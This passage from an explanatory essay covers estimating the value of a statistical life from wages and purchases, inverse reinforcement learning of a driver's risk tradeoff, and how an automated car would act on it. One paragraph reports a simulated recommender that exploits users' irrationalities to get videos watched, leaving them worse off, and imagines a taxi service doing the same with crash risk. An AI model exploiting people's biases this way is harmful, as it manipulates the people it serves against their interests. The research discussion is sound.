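*Risk without reward* (2023) makes a broader criticism, treating wage compensation for dangerous work as a myth. It attributes to Viscusi and other VSL researchers a "freedom of contract" view, in which bargains between workers and employers are enough to set pay and safety, and governments should not override them. But an economist can estimate a VSL from wages without opposing regulation. Dockins and colleagues note that EPA's standard value came from 26 studies, 21 of them wage studies, and EPA used it to count the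 benefits of its own rules. The criticism is stronger against the number itself, because if the worst-off workers get little or nothing for the risks they take, their wages are poor evidence of what safety is worth to them.

Lack of cash limits purchases in much the same way. A driver who would pay $50 a month for a safer car but can't get a loan keeps the old one and appears to have a low VSL.

Sellers also bundle safety with other features. A dealer might offer automatic emergency braking only in a $3,000 package with leather seats. A buyer who would pay $1,000 for the braking system and nothing for the seats will decline the package, while a buyer who loves the seats will get the braking system without thinking about safety. An observer who treats the package as a pure safety purchase will underestimate how much the first buyer values safety and overestimate how much the second does.

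### Laws, courts and lobbying

Officials have limited choices too, which helps explain why the cost per life saved varies so much more among regulations than the VSL does among workers. US law requires OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, to set the most protective feasible limits on toxic substances at work. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA therefore did not have to weigh costs against benefits. So an asbestos rule that costs $89 million per life saved is not good evidence that anyone at OSHA thought preventing a death was worth that much. Courts can also overturn rules that agencies have chosen, as a federal appeals court did in 1991 with most of EPA's ban on asbestos products. Someone who looked only at the rules in force would conclude that the government had rejected the ban, although EPA had adopted it.

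In a 2004 spending law, Congress barred EPA from using its funds to apply different VSLs to adults of different ages. The agency had tried lower values for older people in some side calculations for air-pollution rules, and opponents had attacked this as a "senior discount". The law made EPA's single value for all adults partly a legal requirement, regardless of its economists' views on age.

In 2008, after news reports that the EPA had lowered its value of a statistical life (VSL), a Senate bill proposed to stop the agency from ever using a VSL below its previous highest. Scotton and Taylor report that the bill also objected to using wage studies to value pollution risks, on the grounds that workers accept their risks voluntarily and people who breathe dirty air do not.

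Lobbying distorts the evidence in a less visible way. A company that stands to lose $200 million from a rule has good reason to fight it, while each of the million people it would protect gains only a slightly lower risk of death. If the company defeats a rule that would have cost $2 million per life saved, the usual calculation implies that officials value preventing a death at no more than $2 million, even though they may value it at much more and have failed to overcome the company's opposition.

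### Mistakes

People with plenty of options can still act on false beliefs. If someone weighs money against the risk they perceive, and an observer uses the true risk, then

inferred VSL = actual VSL × (perceived change in risk ÷ true change in risk)

The driver who believed speeding was ten times safer than it was therefore appeared to have a tenth of their actual λ. Exaggerated fears have the opposite effect. A worker with a VSL of $5 million who thinks a job adds a 2-in-10,000 annual risk of death will want an extra $1,000 a year. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, an observer will infer a VSL of $10 million. Wages depend on the perceived difference in risk between jobs, so a worker who overestimates the danger of every job by the same amount will still choose correctly among them.

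Wage data seldom record what workers believe, so tests of this explanation are indirect. One comes from Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues (2005), in *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life*, who followed 2,108 American men through interviews every two years from 1993 to 2001. If workers are slow to learn that a job has become more dangerous, its pay should be slow to rise. The researchers therefore let each change in wages depend on the one before:

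change in log wage = α × change in risk + β × previous change in log wage + other terms

Here α is the immediate effect of risk on pay, and α/(1 − β) is the effect once wages have fully adjusted. The immediate effect implied a VSL of $5.8 million to $7.3 million, depending on how the researchers measured risk, and the full effect implied $8.1 million to $10.3 million. Kniesner and colleagues suggest that workers update their beliefs gradually and can't always change jobs quickly. But the full effect is larger than the immediate one whenever β is between zero and one, and wages could also adjust slowly because employers review pay once a year, so the result is consistent with mistaken beliefs but doesn't establish that workers held them.

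Inattention is an extreme case of the same error. A car buyer who never looks at crash ratings chooses as if all cars were equally safe, so the formula gives an inferred VSL of zero, no matter how much the buyer would have paid for a safer car after reading them.

Habit makes a single decision look like many. Someone who leaves the seat belt off on 1,500 trips a year has probably not weighed the risk 1,500 times, and may not have thought about it since their teens. An observer who counts every trip as a separate choice will become very confident about a tradeoff the driver may have considered only once.

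### Faults in the research

Sometimes the implied values disagree because the estimates are unreliable. Black, Galdo and Liu ran wage regressions on several standard sets of data and varied the way they measured risk, the control variables and the form of the equation. In their simplest models, the positive estimates of the value of a statistical life ranged from $3.7 million to $16.4 million. Many other versions gave negative values, meaning that more dangerous jobs paid less. More flexible equations did not help. They found strong evidence of errors in the measures of job risk and concluded that nobody should use their estimates to set policy.

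Workplace deaths are rare, so an occupation with few workers may have none one year and two the next, even though the danger hasn't changed. These random errors in measured risk weaken the estimated link between risk and pay and pull the estimated VSL toward zero. Kniesner and colleagues reduced the errors by averaging deaths over longer periods. The estimated VSL was $5.3 million using one year of deaths, $6.2 million using three years and $6.7 million using eleven.

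Unrecorded differences between workers can bias estimates of the VSL in either direction. Able workers may use part of their higher earning power to get a safer job, which makes the pay premium for danger look smaller than it is. Skill at avoiding accidents has the opposite effect. Suppose a roofing firm has to offer an extra $1,000 a year to attract its last recruit, who faces a 2-in-10,000 annual risk of death. That recruit's VSL is $5 million. If more careful roofers bring the firm's average risk down to 1 in 10,000, an economist who divides $1,000 by the average risk will get $10 million.

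Panel methods address this by following the same worker over time. In simplified form, a worker's pay is

log wage = α × risk + fixed traits + other terms

Subtracting the equation for one interview from the equation for the next removes fixed traits, such as ability, carefulness and taste for danger, because they are the same in both. This leaves the change in a man's pay when his risk changed, often because he had moved to a different kind of job. Kniesner and colleagues got a VSL of $16.0 million to $17.7 million when they compared different men, and $5.3 million to $6.7 million when they followed each man over time. Fixed traits had apparently made the first estimates two and a half to three times as large as the second.

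Even with the panel method, some of the change in a man's pay when he switches jobs may be for different hours, tasks and prospects rather than danger. When Kniesner and colleagues added controls for broad industry groups, the VSL fell again, to between $3.3 million and $4.4 million. Scotton and Taylor similarly argue that following workers between jobs doesn't separate a job's danger from its other features.

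Publication selection bias affects the average of many studies. A researcher who finds that dangerous jobs pay less may suspect an error and try another equation, or never publish. Suppose the true VSL is $2 million. A small study with a standard error of $3 million will be statistically significant only if it happens to produce an estimate of about $6 million or more. If only significant results reach print, every published study of that size will be at least three times too high, while a large study with a standard error of $500,000 can report $2 million and still be published. The usual correction looks for this pattern by fitting

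estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

and takes b₀, the predicted result of a perfectly precise study, as the corrected average.

Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, corrected wage studies for this bias with a regression on their published results, which lowered the average VSL by 70 to 80 percent. A cut that large would reduce the OECD's mean for wage studies from $8.4 million to about $2 million, well below its $3.5 million mean for studies of purchases. The lower figure would also no longer conflict with the evidence from highway speeds, which gives an upper bound of $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or about $2.8 million in 2022 dollars.

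The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* makes no such correction. One reason is that the correction assumes estimates and their standard errors would be unrelated without bias, but the OECD filled in many missing standard errors partly from the estimates themselves, which creates a relationship. Income could create one too, since both numbers tend to be larger in dollars where wages are higher. The OECD also objects that the correction can't identify the cause of the pattern it detects, and that its result depends on what the analyst assumes about the true spread of VSLs. It also knows of no official guidance that recommends a correction.

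That last reason is about custom, and the others show only that the size of the bias is uncertain. The OECD accepts that it could be large. To limit the bias, it searched widely, included working papers and theses, and kept negative estimates. Restricting the data to journal articles raises the overall mean only from $5.5 million to $5.9 million, which suggests that selection by journals adds little bias. But this comparison can't detect results that researchers discarded before writing a paper. An engineer who takes λ from the OECD's mean for wage studies should allow for the possibility that it is several times too high.

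### What better data can explain

Defenders of wage studies reply that much of the disagreement comes from old data and weak methods. Since 1992 the US government has kept a census of fatal injuries at work, checking each death against at least two documents. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the census has reduced errors in fatality rates and made VSL estimates less uncertain. In the OECD's data, studies that used the census average $5.3 million and other revealed-preference studies average $9.9 million, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

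Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues (2007), in *Pinning Down the Value of Statistical Life*, combined the census with panel methods to explain why published estimates ran from about $0.5 million to $21 million. The 2007 version narrowed the range to $5.5 million to $7.5 million. The version published in 2012 gives $4 million to $10 million, and another copy of its abstract gives $6 million to $10 million. Even the widest of these ranges is less than a third as wide as the original range.

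This reduction of about 70 percent overstates how much the reply explains. The original range covered many groups of workers over several decades, while the narrow one comes from different statistical treatments of a single survey. Better methods can account for most of the high wage estimates, such as the $16 million to $18 million that Kniesner and colleagues got before they followed the same men over time. They don't account for the estimates of $500,000 to $900,000 among soldiers, the gap between wages and purchases, or the spread among regulations. They also haven't settled the effect of publication bias. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* uses a US value of $9.6 million, drawing on analyses that made their own corrections for this bias. If $9.6 million were what remained after a cut of 70 to 80 percent, the uncorrected average would have been at least $32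 million, higher than nearly any wage study has found.

Defenders also argue, more convincingly, that varied values need not be inconsistent. To show that someone's tradeoff is inconsistent, an observer would have to find the same person accepting two different rates for the same kind of risk, with the same income, information and options. A comparison of different groups can't show this, and for the same reason it can't show that anyone's tradeoff is stable. Even Kniesner and colleagues, who followed the same men for up to eight years, estimated a single α for all of them, so they learned how much extra pay went with danger on average, but not whether any one man's rate stayed the same.

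## How an AI system infers a safety tradeoff from behavior

An AI system that drives or plans for one person needs to know the rate at which that person trades safety for convenience, rather than a group average, and it may have little evidence except the person's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the rate by searching for the reward function, a numerical score to be maximized, that would best explain the observed behavior. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for behavior that scores well.

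Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that the two fields independently arrived at much the same equations. The largest published use of IRL they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million trips. The model estimates how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

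### From choices to a reward function

For a safety tradeoff, the procedure has five steps:

1. Record some choices, along with the options the person had and the consequences of each.
2. Write a reward function that contains the unknown quantity. Here, reward = dollars gained − λ × added risk of death.
3. Assume a model of how people with a given reward function choose.
4. For each possible λ, calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with that λ would make exactly the observed choices.
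5. Take the λ with the highest likelihood as the estimate.

People don't always pick their best option, so the model in step 3 has to allow for some randomness. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The number β sets how closely choices follow value. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the option with the highest value. If β is 1 per dollar, each extra dollar of value multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7.

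For a single decision, an option's value is its reward. In a sequence of decisions, an option's value also includes the expected value of the next situation, so a driver may change lanes now partly to be in a better position later. In that case, the system has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers, which takes most of the computing time.

### One person, two choices

Suppose a driver speeds up and saves $2 of time for an added 1-in-a-million risk of death. That is worthwhile only if λ is at most $2 million. The same person refuses $500 to accept an added 1-in-10,000 risk at work, which implies a λ of at least $5 million. A hundred such trips would carry the same added risk as the job and save $200 of time, so this person accepts a risk for $200 on the road that they refuse for $500 at work.

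Set β at 1 per dollar, and let L be λ in millions of dollars. Speeding is then worth 2 − L dollars more than driving normally, and refusing the job is worth 100L − 500 dollars more than taking it. The likelihood is

1 / (1 + exp(L − 2)) × 1 / (1 + exp(500 − 100L))

where the first factor is the probability of speeding and the second is the probability of refusing the job. At a λ of $2 million, speeding has a probability of 50 percent, but the probability of refusing the job is about 1 in 10<sup>130</sup>. At $5 million the two probabilities are 4.7 percent and 50 percent. The likelihood is highest at about $5.05 million, where they are 4.5 percent and 99 percent.

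The standard model therefore estimates λ at $5.05 million and treats the speeding as a mistake. The job choice affects the estimate more because more money is at stake. If λ is $5 million, the driver took on $5 of risk to gain $2, a $3 mistake. If λ is $2 million, the worker turned down $500 to avoid $200 of risk, a $300 mistake. Under Boltzmann rationality, $3 mistakes are fairly common and $300 mistakes are practically impossible.

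A property of the best-fitting reward function also explains the result. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, simulated people with that reward function match the real ones in the total amount of each thing the reward depends on. The person in the example took a total risk of 1 in a million. At $5.05 million, the model predicts a 4.5 percent chance of taking the 1-in-a-million risk and a 0.95 percent chance of taking the 1-in-10,000 risk, which also add up to a total risk of 1 in a million.

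The estimate depends heavily on the assumed noise. In the table below, noise of $1 means a β of 1 per dollar, and noise of $100 means 1 per $100.

| Assumption | Estimated λ |
|---|---|
| $1 of noise in both choices | $5.05 million |
| $100 of noise in both choices | $10.25 million |
| $1 of noise in driving, $100 in the job choice | $3.5 million |
| $1 of noise in both, and 150 speeding trips instead of one | $2.69 million |

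The estimate in the second row is very imprecise, since a λ of $20 million has a likelihood only about 5 percent lower. The third row assumes that noise is proportional to the risk involved, so the model no longer gives more weight to the job choice, and the estimate is halfway between the two bounds. This assumption may be more natural, because someone who hardly notices $1.50 of risk on the road could plausibly misjudge a job offer by $150.

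Repeated mistakes are a problem for any system that infers a person's priorities from a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that such mistakes mislead methods that assume random noise. Under that assumption, errors should cancel out over 150 trips, so a driver who speeds on every trip appears to prefer speeding, even if it is a mistake.

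Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong β does no harm if the observer knows the exact probability of every action. The observer could then find the offer that the person accepts half the time, where the gain equals λ times the risk at any level of noise. Two choices provide far less information than that. The result also assumes that β is the same in every choice. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices between options with direct questions about what an option is worth, and considers equal noise a very strong assumption even for two ways of asking about the same thing.

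Many AI researchers treat the noise as error, while economists usually assume that the person picked the best option for reasons the observer couldn't see. This driver may have been late for a flight, which would make speeding worth far more than $2 that morning. Both interpretations use the same equations, but if the driver was late for a flight, a car that slowed them down would make them miss it rather than correct a mistake.

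### Other explanations of the same choices

The standard model assumes that the driver knows the true risk. If the driver instead believes that speeding adds a 1-in-4-million risk, speeding implies only that λ is at most $8 million, and any λ between $5 million and $8 million explains both choices without treating either as an error. With a λ of $6 million, for example, the driver values the speeding risk at $1.50 and accepts it for $2, but values the job's risk at $600 and refuses it for $500.

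Or the person may know the risks but make a different tradeoff in each setting, with a λ of $1.5 million on the road and $6 million at work, perhaps because they feel in control when driving. The driver again weighs $2 of time against $1.50 of risk, so the probability of speeding is 62 percent under either explanation, compared with 4.5 percent under the standard model. If a driver who misjudges road risks always underestimates them by a factor of four, more driving data wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same probability for every trip.

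Suppose the driver's car has accurate information about the risk and must decide whether to speed up to save $2. If the driver misperceived the risk, the car should count the risk as $6 and stay slow. If the driver accepts a different tradeoff when driving, the car should count the risk as $1.50 and speed up.

Many IRL methods rule out the first explanation by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust stress that this also applies to "model-free" methods, which don't estimate those probabilities and so can appear to assume less. The assumption is doubtful for safety, because indirect evidence suggests that workers are slow to learn how dangerous their jobs are.

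Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs multiplied by values, so a low belief and a low value can lead to the same choice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) simulated decision-makers with known beliefs and values, then tested whether both could be recovered from their choices. The method recovered how consistently the decision-makers pursued their goals, but it could barely separate their beliefs from their values. Adding choices with stated probabilities, where beliefs play no part, solved the problem in theory, but with the same total number of choices it narrowed the range of uncertainty about values by less than 1 percent.

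Researchers can infer beliefs when they already know the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that assumed each server wanted only to win. The researchers could then work out what players believed about the success of different serves, and they attributed poor choices of serve to false beliefs. An observer can't assume the goal when studying safety, because the observer is trying to find out how much the driver cares about dying compared with arriving late.

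### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior:

π = p(R)

They assume the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that produces π no matter what the person wants, and combining that planner with R reproduces the behavior exactly. For the driver, three extreme explanations are:

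- The driver wants nothing and acts out a fixed set of habits.
- The driver wants precisely what they do at each moment and never makes a mistake.
- The driver wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the observed behavior would make the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior itself. The three extreme explanations add almost nothing to that minimum. In the second, for example, the reward function is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.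 A realistic explanation needs much more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also can't rule out reversed goals, because putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner gives the same behavior with a program of about the same length.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these results hold only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than the extreme ones. They give evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their own minds about it, so any realistic account has to include many judgments that behavior doesn't settle. The claim that every reward function fits the behavior doesn't depend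 on the programming language or on this unproven argument.

One objection is that nobody would take the extreme explanations seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about each other that they didn't learn from behavior alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong give an example in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022): someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is bad. Most people would never think to write that down, and Gorman and Armstrong consider a complete list of such assumptions far too long to write by hand.

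For a safety tradeoff, assuming that people would rather live than die, other things equal, rules out the reversed reward function. It doesn't distinguish a driver who misperceives risk from one who cares less about risk on the road. An engineer could assume that everyone has a single λ and that any departure from it is a mistake. The system would then attribute the driver's behavior to misperception, but only because of the engineer's assumption, and no driving record could show whether that assumption was right.

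### Wrong assumptions about the options

The Boltzmann formula sums over all the options the person had, so the observer also has to know them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

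In the two-choice example, suppose the person never read the job offer. The "refusal" then contains no information, so the lower bound of $5 million disappears and the only remaining evidence points to a λ below $2 million. If instead a truck was so close behind the driver that slowing down wasn't possible, the upper bound disappears.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing small grids containing lava to test what happens when a robot infers preferences from a wrong list of the person's options. In most trials the error did no harm, because the robot would have behaved the same way with the correct list. Some errors canceled out on average. The worst results came when the best option was on the robot's list but unavailable to the person, and the list also left out some of the person's real options. In the extreme case, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

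In a further test, the simulated person made a more realistic mistake. They considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so chose a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It therefore got the person's preferences badly wrong and performed poorly. A car could misjudge a driver's preferences in the same way if the driver took a dangerous road because they didn't think of postponing the trip.

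If the person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can easily detect its error, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it switch to a safe default behavior. The robot gets no such sign when there were options the person never noticed.

### Attitudes to risk and fixed limits

Most IRL methods assume that people weigh each outcome by its probability. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people often don't, and that some researchers have developed risk-sensitive versions for this reason. One way to build such a version is to replace the probability p in the reward function with a decision weight w(p):

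reward = dollars gained − λ × w(p)

Psychologists often find that people give small probabilities too much weight, which would make the two choices harder to reconcile. Suppose the person treats a 1-in-a-million risk as ten times larger than it is and a 1-in-10,000 risk as three times larger. Speeding then implies a λ of at most $200,000, and refusing the job implies at least $1.67 million. The gap between the two bounds grows from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of more than 8. But if the person ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000, the speeding puts no bound on λ and the two choices no longer conflict.

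Even with a better description of how people weigh risk, the designer must decide whether ignoring tiny risks is part of what the driver wants or a shortcut the driver would give up after seeing the total risk over a year. The car should ignore tiny risks in the first case and add them up in the second.

In constraint inference, an observer looks for things a person will never do, whatever the benefit, instead of estimating a tradeoff rate. The observer usually starts with a known reward function and searches for options that would have increased the reward but that the person never took. Suppose a driver waits at 20 red lights on empty streets. Running each light would save a minute, worth 33 cents, but add a 1-in-100-million risk of death. With a λ of $5 million, that risk costs 5 cents, so running the light is worth 28 cents more than waiting. At $1 of noise, the chance that the driver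 would wait all 20 times is about 1 in 22 million. If the observer removes "run the light" from the options, the chance rises to 100 percent. A rule against running red lights therefore explains the behavior far better than a λ of $5 million does.

A very high λ would also explain the behavior. It predicts something different from a personal rule only when the stakes are much larger, such as when the driver is taking someone to the hospital, and an observer may never see that happen. The driver may also be avoiding a fine. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if a model leaves out people's beliefs or constraints, the estimated reward function can include their effects. The opposite can happen here, with the observer mistaking a fear of traffic cameras for a personal rule.

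A fixed limit could also explain the two-choice example. Someone with a λ of $1.5 million who never accepts more than a 1-in-100,000 risk in any single decision would speed but refuse the job. But the combined risk of 100 speeding trips would be ten times that limit, so a car that copied the rule trip by trip could expose its owner to much more risk than the owner would accept in one decision.

### How much a wrong model matters

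Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the estimate. Skalse and Abate show that for a broad class of models, including Boltzmann rationality, two very different reward functions can produce almost identical behavior. A small error in the observed behavior can therefore lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. Small errors in how much the person is assumed to discount the future, or in the assumed probabilities of each action's outcomes, such as a crash, can have the same effect.

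Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct cases in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inference, but these cases require a bias that strikes at exactly the actions in the data. Under an additional assumption, they prove that

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

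where c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the rewards move away from their best-fitting values. Improving the model then tightens the limit on the error. Their experiments with simulated biases, and with real people playing a game of landing a spacecraft, fit this pattern.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the first concerns the worst case and the second an average under favorable conditions. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and never establish how often their other condition holds. In the two-choice example, once λ is well above $5 million, refusing the job is practically certain, and raising λ further hardly changes its probability. That makes c almost zero for that choice, so the formula allows an enormous error.

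But the pessimistic result covers reward functions of every possible form, while a safety tradeoff is a single number, λ. If an observer's risk figures are all 10 percent too high, both bounds on λ come out about 9 percent too low, which is tolerable. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions, as a single λ does, might avoid some of their results, provided that the true reward function is still included. A single λ would exclude the true reward function of someone who has separate tradeoffs for work and driving.

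### Ways to narrow the possibilities

One reply is to build known biases into the model. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier research found that an observer who knows what kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. A shortsighted driver, for instance, may reveal preferences in situations where every rational driver would do the same thing. But the bias is hard to know in advance. Skalse and Abate report that an attempt to learn people's biases from data, separately from their goals, ran into serious practical problems.

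*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a simpler correction for AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers. It lowers β for ratings that a cognitive bias is likely to distort, which gives them less weight. The same could be done with safety choices, but the resulting estimate depends heavily on which choices are given less weight. Raising the noise for the job choice to $100 lowers the estimate from $5.05 million to $3.5 million, while giving the speeding less weight leaves it slightly above $5 million.

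A system that learns people's biases could also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends videos to 150 users. One version used both the users' preferences and their irrationalities, solely to get videos watched. Users watched its recommendations 77 percent of the time and ended up worse off than if they had done something else. Another version chose the video each user would most enjoy. Users watched those only 46 percent of the time but ended up better off than if they had done something else. The harm is partly built in, because the simulation assigns no value to satisfying an irrationality. Still, a taxi service that learned that its passengers underestimate crash risks could profit by selling them faster rides they would refuse if they knew the odds.

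Another reply is to observe the person in more varied settings, but this solves a different problem, which arises even for people who never make mistakes. A driver who always takes the highway may like speed or dislike intersections. If every highway in the city is fast and free of intersections, the driver's choices there can't show which. Mathematicians have shown that observing the same person in just two environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

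The newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), makes such observations more efficient by letting the system choose the environments. The system first tries each one to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the one that should teach it the most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward function. The researchers also prove that its error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, even in the worst of the available environments.

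That proof assumes that the person chooses as the model predicts, with a known amount of noise. If they don't, a further error remains, in proportion to how far their choices depart from the model. A carefully chosen set of trips could show that the driver will accept a 1-in-a-million risk for anything above $1.50. This would determine λ multiplied by the perceived risk, but not either one separately. It would also be unethical to vary a driver's real chance of dying to improve an estimate. A simulator avoids this problem, but it carries no risk of death, so the choices people make there may not reveal what they would accept on the road.

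Additional kinds of feedback could make it easier to separate beliefs from values. Freedman and colleagues list comparisons, corrections and ordinary language among the things a robot could learn from. For example, the car could show the driver a message saying that speeding on this trip adds a 1-in-a-million risk. A driver who had thought the risk was 1 in 4 million, and whose λ is $6 million, should now slow down. A driver with a separate tradeoff of $1.5 million on the road should keep speeding. The test adds assumptions, because it works only if the driver reads the message, believes it and understands such a small number. But researchers can check some of these, for example by asking the driver afterward what the message said.

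When the evidence can't settle the matter, a system can still report how uncertain its estimate is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other. The paper studies language models, but its method would also suit the driver. A system using it could report that λ is probably either near $1.5 million on the road or above $5 million everywhere, depending on what the driver believes, instead of giving a single figure of $5.05 million.

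Rawat and Rust note that some predictions hold up even when the reward function remains ambiguous. Both the misperceiving driver and the one with separate tradeoffs will keep speeding for $2 if nothing changes, so a traffic planner can forecast their behavior without knowing why each one speeds. A car that acts on the driver's behalf requires that information, because the two drivers would want it to do different things. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that better models of error would be enough, because they reject preferences as the right target for an AI system.

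## What happens when machines apply inferred tradeoffs

A car that has a value for λ can calculate the speed that minimizes the combined cost of time and risk. Economists disagree about λ, and their different estimates would lead the car to drive at different speeds and kill different numbers of people.

### From λ to a speed

Let v be the car's speed in kilometers per hour and w the dollar value of an hour of the passenger's time. A kilometer takes 1/v hours, so the time costs w/v. Suppose that the risk of a death on each kilometer is av⁴, where a is a constant. Then

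cost per kilometer = w/v + λav⁴

The first term falls as the car speeds up and the second rises. The total is lowest where a little more speed saves exactly as much in time as it adds in risk:

w/v² = 4λav³

Solving for v gives the best speed:

v = (w/4λa)^(1/5)

The fourth power is a rule of thumb from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, who related changes in the average speed on a road to changes in its fatal crashes. Under this rule, 10 percent more speed means about 46 percent more fatal crashes. The constant a has to come from crash statistics. Federal figures put US road deaths in 2023 at about 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles, or 7.8 per billion kilometers. If that is the risk at 100 km/h, a is 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. With w at $20, the formula gives these speeds:

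| λ | Basis | Best speed | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.4 million | Mean of wage studies | 95 km/h | 6.3 |
| $3.5 million | Mean of consumer-market studies | 113 km/h | 12.7 |
| $2 million | Wage studies after a large correction for publication bias | 126 km/h | 19.8 |

On a 100-kilometer trip, a car set to the second value arrives ten minutes earlier than a car set to the first, and adds a 1-in-1.6-million risk of a death. Few passengers would notice that risk, but over a billion kilometers it comes to about six more deaths, which is double the number at the lower speed.

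These speeds are an illustration, not advice. The 7.8 figure is an average over every kind of road, including city streets, where victims are often pedestrians. Nilsson's rule describes the effect of all the traffic on a road speeding up, which may differ from the effect of one car doing so. The formula also leaves out injuries, fuel and speed limits.

The fourth power may be too low as well. When US states raised their rural speed limits in 1987, speeds rose by 4 percent and the death rate by 35 percent, which fits an eighth power better than a fourth. With an eighth power, the best speeds for the first two rows are much closer together, at 90 and 99 km/h, but the faster car still causes 2.2 times as many deaths per kilometer. So a steeper risk curve can make the disagreement about λ harder to see in the cars' speeds, even though it matters just as much.

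### Weighing risks and copying drivers

The formula is a very simple planner, a program that scores the available actions and picks the best. A planner in a real car considers many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path it predicts where everyone else will be, estimates the chance and severity of a collision, and adds up something like

cost of path = time + discomfort + λ × risk of death

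The car then follows the path with the lowest score and repeats the process a moment later. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published a planner of this type in 2023, in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, and tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner scores each path on factors including the total risk to everybody and the risk to the worst-off person, and it has a maximum acceptable risk. Each of these is a number in the program that an engineer can look up and change.

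Software trained to imitate drivers has no such number. It learns to predict what a human driver would do, by adjusting itself to maximize

sum of log P(driver's action | situation)

over millions of recorded moments. The tradeoff is still there, but it is spread through the recordings, and changing it means choosing different drivers or adding a penalty to the training. If seven drivers in ten roll through an empty intersection with a stop sign, software that reproduces their behavior will roll through about 70 percent of the time. Software that always picks the most common action will do it every time. Drivers who misjudge a risk pass on the misjudgment too.

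The two designs also react differently when circumstances change. Suppose people drive at 95 km/h on some road, and a new automated car is only a fifth as likely as a human driver to have a fatal crash at any given speed. An imitator keeps to 95 km/h, so deaths per kilometer fall by 80 percent. A planner with a λ of $8.4 million recalculates and goes 131 km/h, because driving faster now adds less risk. Deaths per kilometer then fall by only 28 percent, because the planner has traded most of the safety gain for shorter trips.

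A passenger with that λ might be happy with the result, although people outside the car get the extra risk without the saved time. The value of time may also change, since someone who can read or work while the car drives loses less from a slow trip. If w falls to $10, the planner in the original example slows from 95 to 82 km/h, but the imitator does not slow down. Copying people's speeds therefore preserves their tradeoff only when the car, the road and the passenger are much like those in the recordings.

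### Driver and passenger

People may want an automated car to drive differently from how they drive, even in the same car on the same road. Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested this with a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017). Participants first drove, and later experienced several automated driving styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. They also preferred the style they thought was theirs, but they usually drove more aggressively than they believed.

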